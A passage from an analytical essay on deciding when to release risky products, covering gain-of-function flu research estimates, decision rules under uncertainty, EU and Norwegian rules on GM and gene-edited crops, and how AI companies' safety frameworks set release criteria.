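Fouchier's multiplication also depends on quarantine and the other precautions working whenever staff need them. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which infectious material left a high-containment laboratory because staff wrongly believed it was safe. People exposed in such an accident may have no vaccine, drugs or quarantine, so several precautions fail together. If one infection in a hundred went unnoticed in this way and spread as freely as the first estimate assumed, the chance of spread would be at least 0.05% to 0.6%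 per infection, about 200 times Fouchier's figure.

These objections make 33 billion years very hard to believe, but they don't show that the top of the other range is correct. Fouchier points out that the 60% death rate comes from confirmed cases, and that people with mild infections may never see a doctor. Lipsitch and Inglesby answer that there was little evidence that many cases had been missed, though they did not consider the question settled.

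They also noticed that one of Fouchier's arguments implies lower benefits as well as lower risk. Suppose only one in four strains that spread between ferrets would be dangerous in people. The pandemic risk would then be a quarter as high, but three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false alarms. A reviewer who uses this assumption to lower the risk therefore has to lower the benefit too.

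The two sides' estimates imply very different break-even points. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, a laboratory would have to save between 2,000 and 1.4 million lives a year to justify its work. With Fouchier's probability, even a pandemic that killed 1.4 billion people would add only 0.04 expected deaths a year, so the laboratory would need to save only one life every 25 years. The gap remains when the risk is added up across laboratories and years. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories working on modified bird flu of this kind as of 2017. If all of them continued for 20 years, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates would imply a 3% to 24% chance of a pandemic, while Fouchier's would imply less than one in 100 million.

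### What the funding criteria did about the gap

The US government published funding criteria for H5N1 research in 2013. According to Epstein, a proposal had to meet seven conditions, including that the virus could evolve naturally, that the research question mattered greatly to public health, and that no safer method could answer it. Epstein considers the natural-evolution condition the most important. If a virus would never evolve naturally, studying it offers little protection, and the research is the most likely source of an outbreak. Reviewers could apply this condition without knowing the chance of an accident, though they still had to judge whether the virus could evolve naturally.

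In October 2014, after several safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House paused new funding for a wider group of experiments while it developed a policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports Gryphon's estimate that accidents in American research of this kind had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. This range is still fiftyfold, but it is far narrower than the gap between the estimates of Fouchier and his critics.

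The Department of Health and Human Services adopted new criteria in December 2017 and lifted the pause. The criteria covered enhanced versions of pathogens that were "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent", according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Reviewers had to find that the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, that no equally effective and safer method existed, and that the potential benefits justified the risks. The criteria set no maximum probability for an accident, so two reviewers could apply them correctly and reach opposite decisions on the same experiment if one believed Fouchier and the other believed Lipsitch and Inglesby.

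A 2024 policy kept the requirement that benefits justify risks but dropped the requirement about natural origins, as Epstein points out. President Trump suspended funding for potentially dangerous experiments in 2025, and in July 2026 his administration banned the most dangerous category instead of weighing its benefits against its risks. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition. The new policy replaces both the 2024 policy and the 2017 criteria, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

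The United States Government (2026) policy bars federal agencies from funding research that has a "substantial risk" of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls under this definition. If it might, they must submit a risk-benefit assessment, and a single independent body must check that the work is not prohibited. The earlier suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance, which is due within 180 days, and set up the review system. A doubtful experiment therefore receives no federal money by default.

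The ban determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't establish how likely an accident is. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "substantial risk", so Fouchier and his critics could resume their argument over whether an experiment falls under the definition. A footnote also instructs reviewers to weigh potential medical benefits against the negative consequences, which restores some of the balancing. The policy withholds federal money but doesn't outlaw the experiments, so a laboratory with only private funding could continue them.

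Lipsitch, who had campaigned for stricter oversight, thinks the new gain-of-function policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to a September 2026 report on Huxiu, a Chinese news site. The same report describes 40 projects suspended since 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports that other experts worry the restrictions will weaken preparations for future outbreaks. If a natural pandemic arrived, nobody could easily tell whether one of the suspended experiments would have helped.

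### Choosing by the worst case

A regulator could ignore the probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. In the opening example, release could cost $1 trillion and delay could cost $10 billion, so maximin favours delay. Sunstein's *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) defends the rule for some decisions in which officials can't assign probabilities, one outcome would be catastrophic, and avoiding it would not cost too much.

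Those limits are necessary because maximin alone gives extreme answers. It would favour the same delay even if the delay cost $900 billion, or if the disaster required a dozen unlikely accidents on the same day. Sunstein's cost condition prevents the first result, but officials must then judge what cost is too high, which is difficult without some idea of the disaster's probability.

Maximin also requires one option to have a clearly milder worst case. For the flu experiments, the worst result of funding is a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, and the worst result of a ban is a natural pandemic that the research would have helped to stop. If either might kill a billion people, maximin gives no reason to prefer one option. The same problem can arise with a new medicine or a powerful AI model that might either cause or prevent a disaster. Maximin is more useful where the worst result of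 withholding a product is only lost money or convenience.

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a related conclusion in 2009 without giving up probabilities. Writing about climate change, he was concerned with how quickly the chance of a disaster falls as its size grows. The following invented figures show why the speed matters:

| Size of disaster | Chance if it falls quickly | Expected loss | Chance if it falls slowly | Expected loss |
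|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | 1% | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.01% | $1 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.0001% | $0.1 billion | 0.01% | $10 billion |
| Total | | $11.1 billion | | $30 billion |

A precaution costing $20 billion is worthwhile only in the slow case, which statisticians call a fat tail. Every further row would then add another $10 billion, and the total would have no limit. Weitzman argued that scientists with limited data on how widely outcomes vary must give extreme outcomes more weight than a bell curve would. Under certain assumptions about how badly people suffer as they lose almost everything, the expected loss becomes infinite, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis has no answer. Capping the size of the disaster produces an answer, but the choice of cap then largely determines it.

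William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2011 that the infinite result holds only if the tail is fat enough and people are willing to give up practically everything to remove even a tiny chance of ruin. Societies don't behave like that, and they couldn't do it for every conceivable disaster at once. He also argued that people can learn about a slow-moving threat and correct their policies before the worst arrives.

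Nordhaus's objection refutes the idea that a possible catastrophe justifies unlimited spending. Weitzman's more modest point still holds, since an assessment that omits the last two rows of the table would miss two-thirds of the expected loss in the fat-tailed case. But a regulator usually can't tell from past data which column applies, because the disasters in the lower rows haven't happened. The benefits of a technology may have a fat tail too, and if expected harm and expected benefit are both unlimited, they can't be compared.

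### Waiting for better information

Delay can also be worthwhile because it gives people time to learn. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this in 1974, using the example of developing wild land. Wilderness can't be restored once it is built on, so a developer who waits keeps both options open. The chance to learn before making an irreversible choice has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

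Suppose a new product has a 95% chance of being safe, in which case releasing it is worth $60 billion. Otherwise it will do $1 trillion of harm that nobody can undo. A one-year wait would reduce the benefit by $10 billion but give scientists time for a study:

| Choice | Result if safe ($ billion) | Result if harmful ($ billion) | Expected value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 60 | −1,000 | 7 |
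| Wait for a study that always detects the harm | 50 | 0 | 47.5 |
| Wait for a study that detects it half the time | 50 | −500 on average | 22.5 |
| Wait for a study that detects nothing, then release | 50 | −1,000 | −2.5 |

Releasing the product now has a positive expected value, so a regulator comparing release only with a permanent ban would allow it. Waiting a year for a perfect study is worth $40.5 billion more than releasing now, and a study with more than a 19% chance of detecting the harm would still justify the wait. If nobody does any research during that year, waiting loses $9.5 billion.

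The calculation still needs a probability of harm, so the wide disagreement among experts remains a problem. With a perfect study, waiting is better than immediate release once that probability exceeds about 1%, much the same cut-off as in the opening example. With a study that detects only a fifth of harmful products, the cut-off rises to nearly 5%. But officials can also ask what they expect to learn in the next year, which is often easier to answer. A maker can plan more easily around a delay tied to a named study than around one that lasts until officials feel reassured.

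The American pause on flu research lasted just over three years and produced Gryphon's assessment, which gave the government an estimate from outside the dispute. But Ritterson and Casagrande, of the firm that did the assessment, still saw a need for basic research on biosafety in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017). A pause on risky experiments doesn't produce that research unless someone also funds it.

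Waiting is much less attractive if the regulator can reverse a release. Suppose the regulator could spot the harm early and withdraw the product after $50 billion of damage instead of $1 trillion. Immediate release would then be worth $54.5 billion, more than waiting for a perfect study. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because some patients may die waiting for a medicine.

### When staged release works

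In a staged release, a small group gets the product first, and the maker or regulator expands access only if the results are good. This keeps some of the benefits of both selling the product and waiting. The arithmetic that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections can also be used to calculate how large a stage must be. If none of 30,000 users suffers a particular injury, the true rate is probably no higher than three in 30,000, or one in 10,000. A stage with 300 users could rule out only rates above one in 100.

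This works best for harms that appear quickly, affect users more or less independently and stop when the product is withdrawn. It works less well for delayed harms, such as the brain infections in patients taking natalizumab. Early users may also differ from later ones. For example, a company that gives a new AI model first to vetted businesses learns little about how criminals will use it.

Rare but enormous harms are even harder to weigh. If one user in a million would use a model to cause a disaster, a first stage with 1,000 users has only a 0.1% chance of including such a person, so it will almost certainly go well despite the danger. A later stage with 100 million users would include about a hundred such people. A successful first stage therefore provides almost no evidence about the risk, and waiting for even one disaster to reveal it may be unacceptable.

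Several AI companies release models in stages on their own servers, where they can restrict or withdraw a model between stages. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't recall them. People who have downloaded copies can run them without the company's monitoring, remove safety training and pass them on. Publishing to a small group first does little good if one member can share the files with everyone else, and theft can have the same effect. A company can test the model on its own servers before publishing, but that evidence comes from a safer form of release. Publishing is still a single irreversible step, and the case for waiting is much stronger than for a service the company can switch off. Even after the company switches off a service, users may still have dangerous instructions that the model gave them.

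### Estimating harms that nobody has seen

If a release is irreversible, a regulator has to estimate its harms in advance. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier AI lacks two things that make this possible in most areas of risk regulation: knowledge of what the harms look like and established models of how often they occur. If a drug might damage the liver, for example, doctors can recognise the damage and already know its consequences, but they need to find out how often the drug causes it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the diagnostic tests, shared vocabulary and reporting systems that allow researchers to count such cases.

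With frontier AI, analysts can't list all the events whose probabilities they would need. They can name broad categories, such as failures of electricity grids or AI-assisted biological attacks, but each could happen in many ways and with very different losses. Carpenter and colleagues also warn against assuming that the worst disaster so far is the worst one possible. Their comparison with drugs and climate change is fair but perhaps too simple, because the three cases of PML that led natalizumab's makers to suspend sales were also a surprise, and regulators learned the rate only by continuing to watch patients.

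Their proposed method has two groups of people taking turns. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a detailed story about a catastrophe, including who acts, what the AI system does and where somebody could have intervened. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, then estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. The agency combines these figures with estimates for disasters that have really happened, publishes the story and the numbers, and begins another story. In simplified form, the expected yearly loss is:

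Expected loss = Σ λₖ × ξₖ

Here λₖ is the expected number of events of type k per year, and ξₖ is the average loss from each one. If underwriters expect an event once in 200 years and a loss of $400 billion, the event adds $2 billion to the expected annual loss. If an analyst who works only from history has a one in four chance of still thinking of the event informally, the analyst will on average count $0.5 billion and miss $1.5 billion.

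The model for this comes from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, time and wind direction. No such attack has happened, but insurers know what they cover in those streets and can add up the claims. However, insurers in this exercise mainly estimate losses, whereas Carpenter and colleagues also want the probability. Estimating the probability is harder, and the precedent gives little reason to think that underwriters can do it well.

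Carpenter and colleagues recognise that estimates about an imagined disaster can't be checked against reality. In their mathematics, they assume that the underwriters' errors make the estimates less precise but cancel out on average. This is optimistic, because underwriters who read the same story and the same news may all err in the same direction. Detail can also mislead them. Every added detail makes a story less probable, but psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, partly to control such problems. They also think that specific stories will restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency.

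A detailed scenario lets underwriters disagree about particular steps, as Fouchier and his critics did, instead of about one overall number. An agency could then commission research on the step that matters most, or require a safeguard that prevents it. But scenarios cover only events that somebody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the ones still missing.

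## Where weighing fails because people disagree about harm and benefit

Some disputes about a release would continue even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, because people disagree about what counts as harm. A seed company may see no damage when pollen from its genetically modified (GM) crop drifts onto an organic farm, while the farmer can no longer sell his crop as GM-free. European governments have had this kind of dispute over GM crops for more than twenty years, under a published test that covers little besides safety.

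### How EU governments vote on crops

A company needs permission to grow or sell a GM crop in the EU, either under Directive 2001/18, which covers releases into the environment, or under a 2003 regulation on food and feed. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews the risks to health and the environment, and the European Commission drafts a decision. A committee of national officials then votes on the draft. According to LSE's *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement* (2017), the committee needs a qualified majority of at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If it can't reach one for or against the draft, an appeal committee votes, and if that vote also fails, the Commission decides.

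Such deadlocks are normal for GM crops but rare in other fields. EU committees of this kind voted 1,946 times in 2012, and only 82 votes ended without a result. The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) reports that governments had never reached a qualified majority on GM crops, in either direction, since the 2003 regulation took effect. In 1998 they had approved MON810, an insect-resistant maize, by ten votes to one with four abstentions. When they voted on another maize, 1507, in 2014, five were in favour, 19 were against and four abstained, but the opponents lacked enough votes under the weighted system of the time.

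The Commission found that most of the objections were not scientific. It is allowed to consider "other legitimate factors" besides EFSA's assessment, but it had never been able to justify an EU-wide ban on those grounds for a product EFSA considered safe. It also could not legally leave an application undecided forever, so it kept having to decide without the governments' support.

European governments that disliked an approval could ban the crop at home only by producing scientific evidence of a serious risk. Nine of them had such bans on MON810 in 2015, when it was the only GM crop that European farmers could legally grow. A government that mainly wanted to protect small farms or a national reputation for natural food therefore had a reason to argue about toxicology instead. Social objections remained part of the dispute, and leaving them out of the test probably made the scientific argument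 less honest.

In 2015 the EU let governments prohibit the growing of a crop for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy, land use or economic effects. According to the European Parliament's summary, a government can ask for its territory to be excluded from the permit within 45 days of the safety assessment's circulation. It can also restrict the crop later on compelling grounds. The same maize can now be legal to grow in Spain and illegal across the border, although the safety assessment is the same for both countries. Each government can openly give its real reason, though the result looks like treating like cases differently.

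The opt-out didn't end the deadlock. The campaign group GMWatch reports in *European Commission must protect our right to grow and eat GM Free* (2017) that 13 governments voted against two new kinds of GM maize in January 2017 and eight voted for them. Neither side had a qualified majority. Opponents could already ban growing the maize in their own countries, so some of them presumably objected to anyone in the EU growing it. The opt-out also doesn't cover imports. Europe imports most of its plant protein for animal feed, largely from countries where nearly all soybeans are genetically modified, so farmers in a country that bans growing GM crops can still feed them to their animals.

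### The 2026 law on gene-edited plants

The EU has since taken many new plants out of this procedure altogether. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants that breeders have altered by gene editing, or by inserting genes from species that could cross with them. It divides them into two categories:

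| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those that nature or conventional breeding could also have produced | All others the law covers, including any edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide |
| Before release | Officials check that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| GM label on food | No | Yes |
| Can a country opt out of growing it? | No | Yes |

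A plant qualifies for category 1 only if its genetic changes stay within limits on size and number. These limits depend partly on how many copies of its genome the plant has. The check involves no risk assessment, and governments' votes on it are only advisory. The old GM rules still cover plants with genes from species they could never cross with. According to the European Commission, the law took effect on 16 July 2026, but the old rules apply to all these plants until 17 July 2028.

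Under the new test, officials can determine from a plant's DNA whether breeding could have produced it. They no longer have to decide whether society wants it. This should make their decisions more predictable, but only because legislators have already made the contested choice. The clearest example is the exception for herbicide-tolerant plants, which is a pesticide policy within a test otherwise based on genetics. Lawmakers worried that these crops encourage farmers to spray more weedkiller and lead to resistant weeds. They acknowledged that this can happen whatever the breeding technique, yet a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance needs no GM permit.

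Breakthrough Journal's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulation* (2026), an essay in favour of deregulation, welcomes the law but argues that it doesn't go far enough. It says regulators should consider only what a plant does and what risks it plausibly poses, and should treat every GM crop like a conventional one. Many of the law's opponents would reply that their main objection was never about the plant's effect on people who eat it.

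### Norway's test of benefit to society

Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 requires officials to consider a release's risks to health and the environment, give substantial weight to whether it benefits society and promotes sustainable development, and take ethics into account. According to the Norwegian government's *Endringer i genteknologiloven*, a 2025 bill to amend the Act, the EU's directives contain no such criteria. Norway is not an EU member but follows many EU rules, and it negotiated the right to keep its own criteria and to ban EU-approved products that fail them.

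The phrase "benefit to society" gives officials little guidance. In 1998 Norway's environment ministry asked the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board how to apply it, along with "sustainable development". In *Sustainability, Benefit to the Community and Ethics* (2009), the board breaks these criteria into narrower questions. To judge benefit to society, it asks whether there is demand for the product, whether the product would help solve a social problem, whether it is better than what is already on sale, and whether it would create jobs or cause problems for existing producers whom the country wants to keep. To judge sustainability, the board asks how the product would affect future generations and poorer countries.

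Only effects inside Norway count as benefits to society, whereas sustainability can also include effects abroad. If a GM soybean raised the incomes of Brazilian farmers, the gain would count under sustainability but not as a benefit to society. A company that reads this distinction can prepare its evidence accordingly, which it could not do from the text of the Act alone.

The guidance doesn't assign fixed weights to the questions, so two board members could agree on a product's effects and still reach opposite conclusions. For example, if a GM salmon feed would cut costs for fish farms but put a few hundred rapeseed growers out of business, the members could disagree about whether the savings justify the lost farms.

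By June 2021 Norway had allowed five carnations with altered colours and banned 13 products that the EU had approved (ten plants, two vaccines and a test kit). Casper Linnestad, of the environment ministry, includes health among the main arguments for the bans, so the social criteria can't explain the whole difference from the EU. Nor do the carnations solve any obvious social problem. Officials may have allowed them because they seemed harmless, which would mean requiring less benefit from a less risky product. That would be sensible, but a maker would need to know how much benefit is required at a given level of risk.

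The best evidence on predictability is an early study, FNI's *Competing knowledge claims and GMO assessment by the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board* (2007). It found that board members increasingly agreed with one another and increasingly rejected applications, while the EU moved the other way. It also found that the clauses on sustainability and benefit gave Norwegian authorities more scope to refuse. An applicant could therefore have predicted the board's answer fairly well, though perhaps more from its past votes than from its published questions, since members who shared a dislike of GM crops would have agreed under almost any wording.

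So the social criteria seem to have let companies know which subjects would come up and let officials refuse products on grounds that no safety test could rebut. Even the default outcome was unclear for most of the Act's history. According to the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters (DNVA, 2023), officials decided only in 2017 that a product with EU approval counts as approved in Norway unless the authorities ban it.

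### What Norway may change

A government committee reviewed the Act in 2023 and split seven to four over gene editing. The majority wanted a tiered system that would fully or partly deregulate edited plants, animals and microorganisms, while the minority wanted officials to keep assessing every case. The members disagreed about values and also about how far anyone can judge the risk of a whole class of organisms in advance. Among public bodies, the Food Safety Authority largely supported the majority and the Environment Agency largely supported the minority.

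In the Norwegian government's *NOU 2023* (2023), the committee unanimously proposed merging the social criteria into a single test of whether a release is ethically justifiable, based on benefit, sustainability, fair distribution and openness. The test would also cover products made from GM organisms, such as oil. It would make distribution an explicit question, but officials would still have to decide how unfair a distribution must be to justify refusal.

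Norway's parliament has so far made smaller changes. In 2025 it removed the social criteria from trials of GM medicines in people and let officials skip them for other experimental releases. The government wanted the second change to encourage trials and innovation. The criteria still apply if a company later seeks permission for an ordinary release, and the committee that reviewed the Act had argued that small trials help produce the evidence of benefit and sustainability that officials need at that point. For example, a company would struggle to show that a drought-resistant barley helps Norwegian farmers before anyone has planted it in Norway.

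In its reply to the committee, the whole advisory board (Bioteknologirådet) wanted to keep the national criteria in merged form. By September 2026, its members disagreed about whether Norway should have its own special requirements, according to the board's chair, Aasen (2026), in *Nye GMO-regler i EU*. Aasen adds that nobody yet knows when or how the EU's law on edited plants will apply in Norway. Developing a new variety takes years, so a breeder starting now can't tell whether the variety will have to pass the social test.

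### Who gains, who loses and who agreed

The natalizumab patients who risked a brain infection were the same people who had fewer relapses. With crops, one group often gains while another loses. Suppose an edited wheat earns 900 farmers an extra €1,000 each, while 100 organic growers lose €4,000 each on testing, buffer strips and rejected grain. The total gain is €900,000 and the total loss €400,000, so a cost-benefit analysis favours release by €500,000.

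The winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, which is why many economists accept such results. But a release criterion that only compares totals doesn't require them to pay that compensation. A regulator could instead give more weight to each euro an organic grower loses. Release would then fail if that weight exceeded 2.25, but no field trial can show whether the right weight is one or three.

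The EU's law reduces the loss without blocking the release. Organic growers may not use edited plants, but unavoidable traces of category 1 plants don't breach the organic rules, and sellers must label category 1 seed. These measures help with certification, but they don't help growers sell to a buyer who insists on grain with no traces.

*Consent* is a separate complaint, because people can object to a risk they weren't asked to accept, even if it is small or good for them. A patient can refuse a drug, but a shopper can refuse GM bread only if the label identifies it, and under the new law food from category 1 plants needs no such label. Delo's *EU sprostila pravila* reports that Slovenia's agriculture ministry opposed the change for this reason, and that Demeter International, a federation of biodynamic farmers, had helped collect about 400,000 signatures on a petition. However, no laboratory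 can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA, so inspectors would have to rely on paperwork to enforce food labelling.

A label lets each shopper decide, but it doesn't protect a farmer from pollen that blows over from a neighbour's field. If every affected person had to agree, one farmer could block a crop that thousands wanted. Governments therefore use voting instead of individual consent for shared risks. The opt-out also relies on voting, but it moves the vote from the EU to each country, where a minority can still be outvoted.

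People disagree about whether *lost jobs and concentrated power* belong in the calculation. Norway's board asks about employment. In the EU, breeders who seek category 1 status must disclose what they know about patents on the plant, but the patents can't affect the decision. Parliament rejected amendments to restrict seed patents when it adopted the law in June 2026, by 431 votes to 201, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *NGT update* (2026). IFOAM Organics Europe, which represents organic producers, warns that patents could concentrate control of the food supply. The Commission must study the patents' effects, including the risk of market concentration.

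It is practical to keep market concentration out of a product-by-product test because concentration can build up across many products without any one of them causing it. If a company patents 200 plants and comes to dominate the seed market, an official reviewing the 140th would have little reason to block it. Competition authorities can look at the whole company, but this only works if they actually do. Critics of AI companies raise a similar worry about harms that build up across many releases.

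People also disagree about whose estimate of the benefit to use. The EU's lawmakers expect edited plants to resist disease, cope with a changing climate and need less water. IFOAM's president, Jan Plagge, calls the claimed benefits "pure speculation". A breeder seeking category 1 status has to show how the edits relate to the intended trait, but not that the trait will help anyone. One defence of this approach is that farmers will stop buying seed that doesn't pay. Their purchases are good evidence that they gain from the seed, but don't show whether their neighbours lose. Norwegian officials have to assess the benefit themselves, which requires information that the EU procedure doesn't collect and that the applicant often knows best.

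### Legislators or regulators

The case for leaving these questions to legislators is that voters can hold them accountable for a choice that evidence can't settle. The judges in *Pfizer* similarly held that scientists have no democratic mandate to decide what risk society should bear. A legislature also decides once for a whole class of products, so two breeders with similar plants should get the same answer. When the European Parliament voted on seed patents, both sides at least knew who had decided and could campaign to change the decision.

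But legislators have to choose categories before most of the products exist. An official who must consider social effects case by case can tell apart a blight-resistant potato that spares farmers several rounds of spraying and an edited ornamental grass that nobody needs and neighbours don't want. Including social questions in the test also means somebody has to answer them in writing. Europe's experience before 2015 suggests that objectors will otherwise present their social concerns as doubts about safety, which does more damage.

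Regulators can best defend their decisions when the statute has already settled whose gains and losses count and what happens when they conflict. Norway's Act lists what officials must consider but lets them decide how much each consideration counts, while the EU's law gives officials nothing to weigh for category 1 plants. A legislature could choose something in between, for example by having the regulator estimate the losses to neighbouring growers and allow release only if the maker compensates them above a stated amount. Officials would then be arguing about an estimate that evidence can improve. This works for losses that legislators can name in advance and express in money, which excludes much of what people fear about GM crops.

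## Release criteria in AI company frameworks and AI laws

EU legislators themselves decided which gene-edited plants can skip a risk assessment, but lawmakers have mostly let frontier model developers write their own release criteria. In December 2026, California required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let them choose how strict to make it. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice had promised to release a model only if they found its risks acceptable, by criteria they largely set themselves. Neither California nor the EU has specified how likely a catastrophe must be before a company must withhold a model.

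### Three company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follow similar steps. Staff test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If the model reaches a stated capability threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and protection against theft of the model's weights. A decision-maker then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's text is the oldest of the three, but OpenAI (2026) still described it in May as the foundation of its approach.

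| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms in scope | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of human control |
| What triggers safeguards | Capability thresholds | "High" or "Critical" capability | "Tracked" or "critical" capability levels |
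| What counts as acceptable | Benefits justify the risks | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Remaining risk is at "an acceptable level" |
| Are benefits weighed? | Yes, in regular risk reports | Not in the stated test | Explicitly for publishing weights, otherwise through "proportionality" |
| Can a rival's model loosen the test? | Yes, with a published analysis | Yes, on three conditions | Yes, as one factor among several |
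| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | "The appropriate governance function" |

None of the companies puts a number on acceptable risk. Google DeepMind's rule is close to circular, because a model that reaches a threshold poses an acceptable risk if safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company lists factors such as how well the safeguards work, how many people will use the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones, but it assigns them no weights. It concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, welcomes several of the latest changes but criticizes the governance section as thin.

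In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented its revision as a stronger account of what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A critic replied in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the text commits the company to little because the sections on safeguards don't state how much assurance it needs. If one reviewer wants to be 99% sure that a filter will stop would-be bomb makers and another is satisfied with 80%, they could both apply the test honestly and reach opposite decisions.

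Anthropic comes closest to an explicit harm-benefit criterion. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, which must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. But the policy gives no method for comparing them, and it allows a broad range of benefits. When Anthropic relies on comparisons with its competitors, it may count its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. One section of the August 2026 report covers the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier company, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. A drug maker, by contrast, can't ask the FDA to count the good it might do with its profits as a benefit of the drug. Anthropic's argument could still be right, but a company is badly placed to judge how much the world needs it to keep operating.

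Anthropic's criteria used to be more like rules. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's abilities were well below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The 2026 policy describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make, because Anthropic found lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future models. Anthropic had already stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024 because it thought they might miss new dangers or be too cautious. As with other standards, outsiders can't work out in advance what the company will accept.

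Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe how an organisation using established risk management usually decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses the risk. They warn that emerging practices for frontier AI may undermine established frameworks. Google DeepMind, for example, may choose its safeguards only once a model has reached a threshold. It can then fit them to the actual danger, but by then it will also know how much a delay would cost.

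Companies can also change their criteria at any time. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, partly because rushing made the tests worse. It went through five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic records each change and usually gives reasons, which is roughly what the Supreme Court requires of a federal agency that changes its position, but citizens can't ask a court to check whether Anthropic's reasons were good.

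### When a rival's model loosens the test

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools pose. If criminals can freely download a model that writes malicious software, withholding an equally capable one protects few people and deprives honest users of its benefits.

If every company applies a marginal-risk test, each release can pass while the total risk grows. Suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1% without AI, and the first capable model with weak safeguards doubles it to 2%. Four rivals then release equally capable models. Each adds only 0.1 percentage points, since most would-be attackers can already use the first one. All four pass the test, and the total reaches 2.4%. Even the first company can argue that withdrawing its model would make little difference while the other four remain, but if all five withdrew, the risk would fall by more than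 half. The test also treats equally capable models differently depending on which came out first.

The companies measure danger against more than one baseline. Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds measure how much harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives, as an example baseline, a world with only the best models of 2023. These baselines do not change as competitors' models improve. But when the companies decide whether to accept the risk, they may compare a model with those competitors currently have on the market, so a model can cross a danger threshold and still be approved for release.

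Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its clause, OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic must publish an analysis of its competitors. If marginal risk played a major role, the report must be approved by its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission. Google DeepMind's text doesn't require the company to announce such a decision or get separate approval, so its clause is the easiest of the three to use without public notice.

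Competitors' progress can also make Anthropic's test stricter. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a highly capable model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic must match their overall protection. Both commitments depend on information about competitors that Anthropic expects it will often lack.

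Anthropic's previous policy promised acceptable safeguards regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic dropped that promise because of what it calls a collective action problem, in which the least careful companies determine how fast AI develops if the careful ones stop alone. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that the company has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Both descriptions are accurate. Anthropic thinks the best remedy is for third parties to judge every frontier developer's safety arguments, which implies that a company's own criterion can't solve the problem.

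### The limited release of Mythos Preview

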